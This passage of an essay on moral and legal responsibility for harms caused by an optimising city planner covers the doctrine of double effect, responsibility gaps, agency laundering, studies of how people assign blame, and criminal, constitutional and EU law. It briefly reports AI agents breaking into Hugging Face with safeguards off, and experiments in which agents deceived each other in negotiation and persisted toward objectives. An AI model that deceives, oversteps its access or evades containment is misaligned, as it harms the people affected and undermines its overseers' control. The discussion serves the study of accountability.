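The vendor might repeat that the planner needed the households to leave, not to suffer. Warren Quinn's *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989) restates the doctrine to avoid this problem. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves its purpose precisely because it involves them, when it can foresee that this will harm them. The payment holds meet this test, however sharply anyone distinguishes unpaid rent from distress. But the city is removing people as an obstacle, which Quinn thinks is less bad than exploiting their presence.

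T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that the doctrine is wrong to make the permissibility of an act depend on intention. He builds on Judith Jarvis Thomson's point that if a pilot asks whether he may bomb a factory beside a hospital, it would be absurd to reply that it depends on what he will be intending when he releases the bombs. He needs to know what the factory makes and how many people will die. Scanlon explains the case of the two bombers in the same way, arguing that destroying a weapons factory can sometimes justify endangering civilians but frightening the population can't, whatever either pilot intends.

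Scanlon still gives intention a role. He separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning, which depends on what the agent's reasons show about their attitude to other people, and he thinks blame depends on the meaning. This distinction fits the city. A council deciding whether to stop the trains next Saturday needs to know how many patients will be stranded and what else would keep the square calm. It doesn't need to know the police commander's motives, though they do matter in deciding afterwards whether he should keep his job.

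One reply to Scanlon comes from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel observes that someone who aims at an evil is guided by it, and will adjust their actions if it becomes less likely to happen. Suppose the city's households borrow from relatives and get through the first payment hold. A planner that relies on hardship will then search for a longer hold, whereas one that strands patients only as a side effect won't change its plan if they find taxis. This difference matters because the council is approving a standing policy that will determine many later actions. Scanlon could accept all this, since he allows that intentions help to predict conduct. But it gives the council a reason to care what a system aims at before deciding whether anyone deserves blame, even if the software has no attitudes.

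### The responsibility gap

The officials who read the results of the trial knew what they were doing. Often nobody does. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would produce more and more harms for which no person could fairly take the blame. He relied on two conditions that most accounts of responsibility share:

- **Control:** the person could freely decide what to do, choosing from suitable alternatives.
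- **Knowledge:** the person knew the relevant facts.

Matthias explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that rewrites its own rules while in use fits neither case. His example is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's owner hadn't told it to ignore the 34th floor.

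In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession, since it moves the question from the machine's decision to the decision to install the machine. Another of his examples supports his argument even less. Programmers build a system for diagnosing lung cancer so that it almost never misses a case. That may be an excellent trade-off, but they make it knowing that the system will therefore frighten some healthy people.

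Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the argument its best-known form. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It has not malfunctioned, and it had reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. He considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
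- **The commanding officer** would answer for a stray artillery shell, having accepted that risk by firing. But this weapon really chooses its own targets, so he would be answering for decisions he didn't control.
- **The machine** can't be punished, because punishment requires an ability to suffer that would move us to pity if we later found the machine innocent.

An operator who cites a responsibility gap as a defence usually overlooks Sparrow's conclusion. He argues that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, and that it would therefore be wrong to use autonomous weapons, because nobody could answer for the deaths they cause.

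Sparrow's argument also assumes more autonomy than most public systems have. He compares his robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't fully understand what makes those decisions wrong. He places both in an unclear region between tools, whose users are responsible for them, and full moral persons. The city's planner is much closer to a tool, since somebody defined its score and gave it a list of three or four permitted actions.

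Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever harm an automated system does. If a mayor did this for the planner, somebody would be certain to have to apologise, pay compensation and perhaps resign. But a mayor who hadn't foreseen the harm would still be less guilty than one who had.

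### Reasons to doubt the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who decides whether to send a weapon can control whether it does harm without controlling how it picks a target. The same is true of an official who can switch the planner off.

Daniel Tigard makes a different objection in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Holding someone responsible can mean tracing an act to their character, asking them for reasons, or imposing a sanction. In ordinary life, one of these can apply without the others, and people regularly adjust them to new cases. So even if one doesn't apply to a harm, another may. Kiener (2025) goes further and thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. This describes a city project rather well, because the vendor, the procurement office, the official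 who set the weights and the duty manager each did something without which the harm would not have happened.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it should trouble anyone. People cope with lightning without finding a culprit. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a gap, because some decisions are so painful that it is a relief not to be responsible for them. That may be right for a doctor who has one ventilator and two dying patients. It is harder to accept for a city, because officials get the relief while the people who wanted an answer from them lose out.

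Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), is the most useful treatment for an assessor, and it takes hard cases seriously. In one, a good care home uses lifting robots that physical therapists helped to design. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders. Nobody was careless. Porter accepts that the people involved lacked knowledge and control at that moment, but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because they had delegated the task to the robot.

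The first question is who the harm is attributable to, and so whose conduct it makes sense to assess. Porter includes both the people who delegated to the system on the spot and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. The second question is whether these people are also blameworthy. They are if they were negligent, if they weighed only the size and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if the system's purpose didn't justify imposing the risk.

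This may seem too strict, since it traces harm to people who took every reasonable precaution. Separating the two questions partly answers this objection. The care home manager has to explain himself to the injured man, but he may then turn out to deserve no blame. In the city, the officials would probably deserve blame even if nobody had foreseen a single missed appointment, because they let software stop the trains to improve a statistic, apparently without anyone asking who needed the trains.

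### Where a gap is plausible

Much of this disagreement disappears once one asks which kind of system did the harm.

A fixed rule leaves no gap in responsibility. Matthias himself holds the programmer of such software responsible for its errors, because anyone can inspect explicit rules and correct them. The officials who adopted Robodebt's averaging formula could have worked out on paper what it would do to a casual worker.

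A risk score is harder to interpret, particularly if it comes from a neural network, and developers may be unable to say why it flagged one claimant and not her neighbour. But a city can test a frozen score before using it and find out how often it is wrong. Matthias replies that knowing the error rate doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but a brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand will burst can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Likewise, whoever chose the score at which payments stop is responsible for the wrongly flagged claimants as a group.

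Matthias's argument works best for closed-loop allocators that learn by trial and error, because mistakes are part of how they learn. Suppose a patrol allocator withdraws officers from a shopping street for a week as an experiment, and burglars empty a pharmacy. Somebody chose to let software experiment on residents, even though nobody chose the street or the week. So even here the responsibility gap covers only those details and any kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Researchers publicly described runaway feedback in 2016 and 2017, so a city that buys such a system now has reason to expect it.

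When a planner causes harm, blame depends on who could read its forecasts. If the logs contained forecasts of hardship, the officials could have read them and removed payment holds from the list of actions. If the vendor saw those forecasts and then deleted hardship from the model, the vendor is responsible for that. Plausibly, no one is to blame if the planner learned its own unreadable model and found a harmful method that competent people had looked for and missed.

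Even then, the responsibility gap lasts only until the hospital writes to say that 40 patients have missed treatment. From that day the officials meet both of Matthias's conditions, because they know about the harm and have always been able to switch the system off. Whether they are to blame for the earlier Saturdays remains doubtful, and depends on whether they ought to have asked sooner.

### Blaming the system itself

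Sparrow objected to blaming machines because they can't suffer, but not everyone thinks punishment is the right test. The Gradient essay *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes his view directly. In any case, blame seems to depend on something prior to punishment. We don't blame a toddler who pushes another child into a pond as we would blame an adult, although the toddler may have meant to do it and would certainly cry if punished.

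List and Pettit's *Group Agency* sets out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent faces a choice with something good or bad at stake, can understand and judge the options in those terms, and can control which one it chooses. The planner meets the first condition and arguably the third. It fails the second, since its model compares incidents and costs and contains nothing about what anyone owes a sick person. Adding a heavy penalty for missed treatments would make the planner behave better, but it would handle that penalty the same way it handles the price of stewards.

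The second requirement is being able to answer for what one has done. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) follow philosophers who understand blame as a demand that someone justify themselves. They point out that we might resent a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship, or admire one who brings it through a storm. If an autopilot brings the ship home, we may be impressed or relieved, but it would be odd to admire its character.

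Language models complicate this, because they can discuss moral reasons fluently and apologise on request. If the city attached one to the planner, a patient could ask for a justification and get a polite reply. But the reply wouldn't come from the planner that stopped the trains, and it wouldn't affect the next closure. A system would be a more serious candidate for blame if its moral reasoning governed its choices and changed when someone showed it that it was wrong. Porter thinks that no current system is a moral agent, but she finds the idea that a later one might be coherent. If one were, she would give it a small share of the responsibility.

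The city government, by contrast, can already meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions. It has lawyers, a complaints office and a council that debates right and wrong in public, and it can change its policy in response. So it can properly be blamed even when its software can't be.

### Agency laundering and accountability sinks

If blame requires someone to give an account, an institution can avoid blame by making sure nobody knows whom to ask. Rubel and colleagues call one way of doing this agency laundering. In their first example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters, so he hands the decision to a committee whose members he knows will abolish it. When people complain, he says the committee decided.

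On their definition, an agent launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. it gives a process, person or thing a causal role in that area;
3. it credits that thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself;
5. as a consequence, it fails to account properly for something it is responsible for.

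The fifth condition matters most. If a head of department sets up the same committee because he believes in democratic decisions, and says so, his account of what he did is true.

Rubel and colleagues' public-sector case is the Houston school district in Texas, which used a commercial statistical system called EVAAS in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. Teachers couldn't check their own scores, because each teacher's score depended on so many others that correcting one meant recalculating all of them. The district told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective, which was probably untrue in many cases.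 Rubel and colleagues consider this worse than secrecy because it misled anyone who asked for the reason.

Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with a Wisconsin criminal case in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score before sentencing a man named Loomis. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had also given independent reasons, but it barred courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge might have been fooling himself about how much the score influenced him, but he still had to give reasons that other people could challenge. The city could similarly require an official who suspends transit to give written reasons that don't mention the score.

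Requiring human approval can also obscure who is responsible. Rubel and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could hardly influence. If a duty officer has 30 seconds to approve each of the planner's closures and has never seen a forecast for the hospital, his approval mainly protects the people who designed the procedure from blame.

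Rubel and colleagues argue that a company can use the responsibility gap to launder its agency. A toy company does this if it sells a learning robot without testing whether it can knock over a toddler, then explains that nobody can predict a learning machine. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist. Matthias now seems more worried about power than about unpredictability. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

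Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes a wider pattern in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An accountability sink is an arrangement that takes a decision away from anyone who could change it. If an airline removes a passenger from an overbooked flight, the passenger can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant has no power to change the policy, and whoever wrote it never hears the complaint. For Davies, the essential feature is this broken link between the people a decision affects and the people who could revise it. Unlike laundering, which involves misleading someone, a sink can form without any deception, when a sensible organisation writes rules to save time.

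A 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian applies Davies's idea to talk about machines that want things, calling superintelligent AI the ultimate accountability sink. It argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI presented the event as the discovery of a mysterious creature, which distracted people from the company's lax security and from why it had run the agents with safeguards off. On this view, every discussion of what a system intends helps its makers avoid blame.

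The warning is fair, but it isn't a reason to stop the discussion. METR could be right about what the agents seemed to be after, and OpenAI could still have contained them badly. METR's finding may also help show what better containment would require.

Denying that machines have aims can also protect an institution, as the press officer's defence did. The trial with the emergency fund happened only because someone asked what the planner was aiming at, and without its results nobody could ask the officials why they kept the payment holds. Whether we say the machine has aims or deny it, we evade the question of blame if we leave out the person who chose the score.

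Experiments suggest that people take advantage of vague objectives. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. Participants who used the dial never had to tell the machine to lie, just as an official who increases the weight on recorded incidents never has to tell the planner to send the witnesses home. But an experiment with small sums of money can't show how often officials would exploit that.

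### How people assign intent and blame

When people argue publicly about a case like the city's, they draw on everyday habits of judgement, some of which psychologists have found to be odd. Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) reports an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says that he doesn't care at all about the environment and starts the programme. The other half read the same story, except that the programme will help the environment. In the first group, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the second group said that he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories.

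On average, participants in this experiment and a similar one gave agents who did harm 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and agents who did good 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Knobe concludes that moral judgement is part of how people apply the word "intentionally". Others think the wish to blame the chairman distorts people's answers. In a follow-up, Knobe found that far fewer people would say harming the environment was the chairman's *intention*. People therefore seem to judge him much as philosophers judge Anscombe's man at the pump.

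An assessor can therefore expect most people to agree that "the city intentionally stranded the patients" if officials knew the patients would be stranded and didn't care. Those people may be entitled to say so, but a survey in which 80% of residents agreed would not be evidence that anyone aimed to strand the patients.

In the experiments reported in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by their results. César Hidalgo and colleagues wrote roughly 80 scenarios and told each participant, at random, that either a person or a machine had acted. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. Whoever is in charge can try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the town for certain. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged an algorithm more harshly than a politician who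 had made the same choice. They generally judged machines more harshly for accidents that caused physical harm, and people more harshly for unfairness.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants from the United States, Canada and Norway, who read about a hiring process that disadvantaged women. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had made the selection than if a person had, because they didn't think of the algorithm as prejudiced. They also held the company less responsible and were less inclined to find it legally liable. Outrage rose when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the software. The machine's lack of motive therefore seems to protect the institution from blame, at least until people are given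 evidence of a human motive.

Attributing a mind to the machine carries the opposite risk. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more sophisticated it was, the more willing people were to say that it knew of the danger and to blame it. The results also suggested that they then blamed its human user less.

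In three studies with 1,153 participants, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people blamed designers and users more when the outcome was unfair or harmful. Unfairness and harm made little or no difference to how much participants blamed the AI system. That depended instead on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed anyone.

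These participants all read short stories about strangers, and someone whose own benefits have stopped may react differently. But the findings give an assessor reason to distrust a first impression of a case involving software. One check is to rewrite the case, replacing the planner with a clerk who follows the same instructions, sees the same forecasts and holds the same 60 payments. If the officials who instructed the clerk would look guilty, they should still look guilty when a computer follows those instructions.

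## What the law requires: intent, imputed intent, or none

Blame and legal liability do not always coincide, for officials or for vendors. Liability depends on the rule that the victims or the prosecutor rely on. Some rules require proof that a person meant to cause a result or knew it would follow. Others let a court attribute a state of mind to someone because of what a machine did. Many require no proof of any state of mind, and under those the press officer's claim that the system had no intent is irrelevant.

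### Criminal fault

American discussions of criminal intent usually start from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy. It sets out four levels of fault. For the result of an act, they are roughly:

- purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object;
- knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain;
- recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
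- negligence: the person ought to be aware of such a risk but isn't.

Under the Code, purpose corresponds to direct intent and knowledge to oblique intent. Recklessness and negligence both require conduct that falls grossly short of the proper standard. Recklessness is enough unless an offence specifies otherwise, so a conviction often doesn't depend on whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

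Suppose one of the city's stranded patients dies after missing dialysis. Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser offence. The officials didn't aim to cause the death. After the hospital's letter, they knew that patients would miss treatment, but probably not that anyone was practically certain to die. If the letter warned of deaths and the officials still stopped the trains again, recklessness fits best.

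The payment holds are harder to prosecute, even though they worked by causing hardship. Causing hardship isn't itself a crime, so the prosecutor needs an offence that covers it. The Code's offence of official oppression covers officials who infringe people's property rights or deny them a legal right, but only if the officials know their conduct is illegal. Officials who wanted the hardship but believed the holds were lawful would not be guilty. Robodebt raised the same difficulty of proving what officials knew.

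English law takes its test for oblique intent from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The Lords held that this was too wide and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Under the Lords' test, when a defendant didn't aim to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was a virtually certain result of what he did and he realised this.

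Even then the jury doesn't have to find intention. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), where the attackers threw a young man who couldn't swim from a bridge, the Court of Appeal treated foresight of a virtual certainty as evidence of intention, not as intention itself. Under Ashton's definition of oblique intent, by contrast, a result counts as intended whenever its probability passes the threshold. For the city, it also matters which result the *Woollin* test is applied to, because missed appointments may have been virtually certain when death or serious injury was not.

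In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay propose that prosecutors look at the decision to deploy a system instead of the moment when it does harm. In their experiments, AI agents kept to their objective in all fifty trials in which one approach after another failed, and agents that negotiated with each other used deception to get better terms. They argue that as such results accumulate, people who release such systems in finance or health care have a harder time denying that they knew the risk. They add that deliberately avoiding a stress test might count as wilful blindness.

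That argument is reasonable against a vendor that builds such agents for a living. It is weaker against a transport official, because recklessness requires that the official was aware of the risk, and a published experiment doesn't show that. The hospital's letter would be far better evidence of that awareness.

Gervais and Nay also suggest offences of endangerment, which don't require anyone to be hurt. The Model Penal Code already makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Stopping the only trains to a dialysis unit could qualify even if every patient survived. Gervais and Nay still want criminal law to be a last resort, because stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would damage its credibility.

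### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection has a stricter test of intent than most criminal offences. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, challenged a verbal test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that an unequal effect alone doesn't violate the Constitution. The challenger has to prove a discriminatory purpose, although the effect can be part of the evidence for it.

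The Supreme Court defined such a purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislators almost certainly foresaw that this would keep women out of the better jobs. The Court still upheld the law, because knowing that a policy will harm an identifiable group, even with certainty, does not amount to a discriminatory purpose. The decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," that harm.

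The guarantee test makes a similar distinction. If half the veterans had been women, Massachusetts would presumably still have wanted to reward them. Similarly, the city stopped the trains in spite of the missed treatments. If somebody had added hospital queues to the disorder score so that patients would stay away, the city would have acted because of the effect on patients.

The city held payments because of the hardship, but a household could still lose an equal protection case, even though the harm was fully intended. These cases usually succeed only if the group is defined by something like race or sex. The Supreme Court generally accepts laws that disadvantage poor or disabled people if the laws are rationally connected to a legitimate aim. Even if 50 of the 60 households were black, a court might well conclude that the city acted because of their poverty and in spite of their race,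 since the planner chose them because they were poor enough to leave.

Proxies cause the same difficulty. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an American health-care algorithm that gave black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. The algorithm was representative of tools that affect about 200 million people a year, and its designers had used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. If a public hospital used such a tool, patients could easily show the unequal effect, but nothing about the use of spending data suggests that anyone chose it because of race.

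*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lists kinds of evidence that can reveal a purpose, including the history of a decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time. For software, such evidence would include the record of who changed a weight, when and why. If the evidence shows that race was one motive, the city can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive. The word "reaffirmed" in *Feeney* also helps claimants, because officials who renew a contract after reading a report on the system's effects have made a new decision.

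### Looking for the intent in a person

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its outside price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether if there were too few orders to work out a real price. The software sold ether at about that rate, some 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

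SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes the trial judge as looking to what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant part of the program. B2C2 won, and a majority of four judges agreed on appeal, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) reasoned that a deterministic program gives the same output for the same input and can generally do only what its programmer made it do. One can therefore work backwards from the output to the programmer's state of mind.

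The appeal judges extended the trial judge's rule to cover what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew up to the moment of the contract, because a programmer may learn of a problem after writing the program and leave it running to profit. The programmer did not have to foresee the particular mistake. It would be enough that the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and wrote the program to take advantage of that. B2C2's programmer had not done so. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices.

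*Quoine* was a contract dispute between companies, but its method suits a scheme like Robodebt. Somebody chose the averaging formula, which produced the same debt from the same figures every time. The extension in time matters even more, because the people running the scheme kept using the formula after a tribunal had ruled against it.

The method works less well for a system that learns, because no programmer decided what its outputs would be. The city's vendor wrote the code that trained the planner, but nobody wrote a rule that payments should stop before a rally. This is true even if the system always gives the same output for the same input, as a frozen neural network can. An assessor can still use the other half of the judgment and ask whether the developers expected this type of harm and designed the system to exploit it, or whether the city found out later and kept it running.

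Petrin (2026) similarly argues that doctrines for attributing wrongs to a company become harder to apply if they depend on one human being's fault, because AI systems can be opaque and act with little supervision. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would use the way a system operates as indirect evidence of human fault. If the planner's logs contained a forecast of hardship every week for two years, a court would have some evidence about whether the people whose job was to read them were at fault. In Australia, systems intentionality is another way to infer an organisation's state of mind.

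### Functional intent or objective standards

Gervais and Nay think that the search for a mind, human or artificial, misunderstands what intent does in law. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. The law similarly attributes intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then assign the consequences to the people or organisations behind it. They list five factors that strengthen the case for doing so:

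- The system takes the initiative and chooses its own means.
- It keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.
- Its design leads people to rely on it.
- Nobody can properly explain its behaviour.
- It operates in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people.

The city's planner meets several of these, although it doesn't try to win anyone's trust. But some of the factors, such as opacity and risk, have little to do with intent. A system isn't more purposeful because it is opaque or used in a hospital. Gervais and Nay use these two to relieve victims of the burden of proof, and both are good reasons to do so, but a reader could mistake the resulting finding of "intent" for evidence of what the planner was aiming at.

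One objection is that courts that attribute intent to software are in effect treating it as a legal person. Gervais and Nay answer that personhood brings a set of rights and duties, whereas attribution applies to one legal question at a time and leaves a human or corporate defendant to pay. The law already holds employers liable for their employees' conduct in this way.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that present AI programs don't have intentions as people do. Rules that depend on intent might therefore give immunity to anyone who uses software in place of a person. To prevent this, they would hold the people who design, maintain and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what those people intended. In their view, nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing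 a human agent with a program.

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's article as an example of denying that machines can have intentions, but the two proposals are closer than that suggests. Ayres and Balkin would also let the law ascribe intentions where necessary, by presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Both proposals ultimately hold people and organisations responsible.

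They differ more over what a court would have to examine. For Gervais and Nay, the planner's behaviour affects whether its conduct should count as intentional, and the answer can vary between contract, tort and criminal law. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the planner is presumed to have intended both the hardship and the missed treatments because both were foreseeable, which removes the distinction that the formal tests were designed to find. This matters little in a claim for compensation, because the victims' losses are the same whether or not the planner intended them.

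It would be a more serious fault in a criminal trial. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a subjective state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, which software doesn't have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had understood that his messages could frighten people, because a lower standard might deter others from speaking freely. But the defendant would still be a human being, and an official's liberty is at stake whether she acted through a clerk or a planner. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this. They would apply the ordinary rules, including those about malice, to someone who prompts a language model to get defamatory claims about a public figure and then publishes them.

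Treating the planner as the city's agent also faces a technical obstacle. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, and quotes the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law in support. It also cites Simon Chesterman's warning that agency becomes less useful where a system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. A claimant can avoid the obstacle by arguing that the city itself acted, using the planner as its instrument.

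### Rules that need no intent

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting their behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban on manipulation uses the same phrase. According to the Act's recitals, the provider or user need not have intended the harm. Purpose can still matter under the ban on manipulation, however, because it applies to techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".

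The households could argue that the payment holds exploit their poverty and have the effect of making them move away. The city would reply that withholding money changes people's circumstances without distorting how they decide. Both arguments fit the wording. The patients have a weaker case, since stopping a train prevents them from travelling but doesn't affect their decision to go.

The Act bans only some predictive policing. It prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A list of likely offenders could be illegal, depending on what information was used to make it. The ban generally doesn't cover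 forecasts for places, like PredPol's, so it doesn't address runaway feedback between patrols and records. It also doesn't cover fixed rules, which the Act doesn't count as AI.

Regulators enforce the bans and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documentation and logs, and deployers to monitor them, though most of these duties don't yet apply. It doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make causation easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, as *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* notes. (Gervais and Nay date the withdrawal to 2024.) Victims therefore depend on national law and EU rules on defective products.

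Human rights law can reach a system even if nobody outside government has seen how it works. The Dutch state used a system called SyRI to combine records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits and flag people for fraud investigation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and the safeguards didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court didn't have to find that anyone meant to stigmatise the residents to reach these conclusions.

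The state didn't appeal, so the judgment is final. It binds no other country and concerned one set of Dutch rules, but it shows how secrecy can count against a government. Refusing to explain a system makes intent harder to prove, but under the court's reasoning it also weakens the operator's claim that the intrusion is justified.

In the United States, people who lose benefits may have a claim about procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it found that disability benefits didn't require a hearing beforehand, and said courts should weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. The city's households would need to show that it cut off money they were entitled to without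 giving them a fair chance to object, but not that it wanted them to suffer. An error rate like that of MiDAS would count heavily against the city when a court weighed the risk of error.

Strict product liability goes further and doesn't require carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have to put it into national law by that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant has to prove that:

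1. the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires;
2. they suffered a type of damage that the directive covers;
3. the defect caused it.

Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive takes account of how a product may behave as it continues to learn, so a manufacturer can't defend itself simply by saying that the system changed after the sale.

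The directive reverses the ranking of the city's two harms. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a patient whose health worsened after a missed appointment could claim against the vendor. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A household that fell behind with its rent would have no claim unless someone in it became ill, even though its hardship was the reason the holds worked. The city would not normally be liable under the directive unless it had built or substantially modified the planner.

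### Layers of choice, and animals

Hilbert tries to unify these routes by tracing every AI output back to human choices. The American cases he discusses use different doctrines, but he thinks they all attach liability to decisions people made when designing or using a system. He divides those decisions into five layers, numbered 0 to 4. The right-hand column applies them to the city.

| Layer | What people choose | In the city |
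|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system will optimise | Officials choose recorded incidents |
| 1. Training | Data, architecture and corrections | The vendor trains the forecasts and later removes hardship |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, users and safeguards | The city permits transit closures without checking on the hospital |
| 3. Use | Instructions on a particular occasion | A duty manager enters the details of Saturday's rally |
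| 4. Continuing care | Monitoring and correction | Officials receive the hospital's letter |

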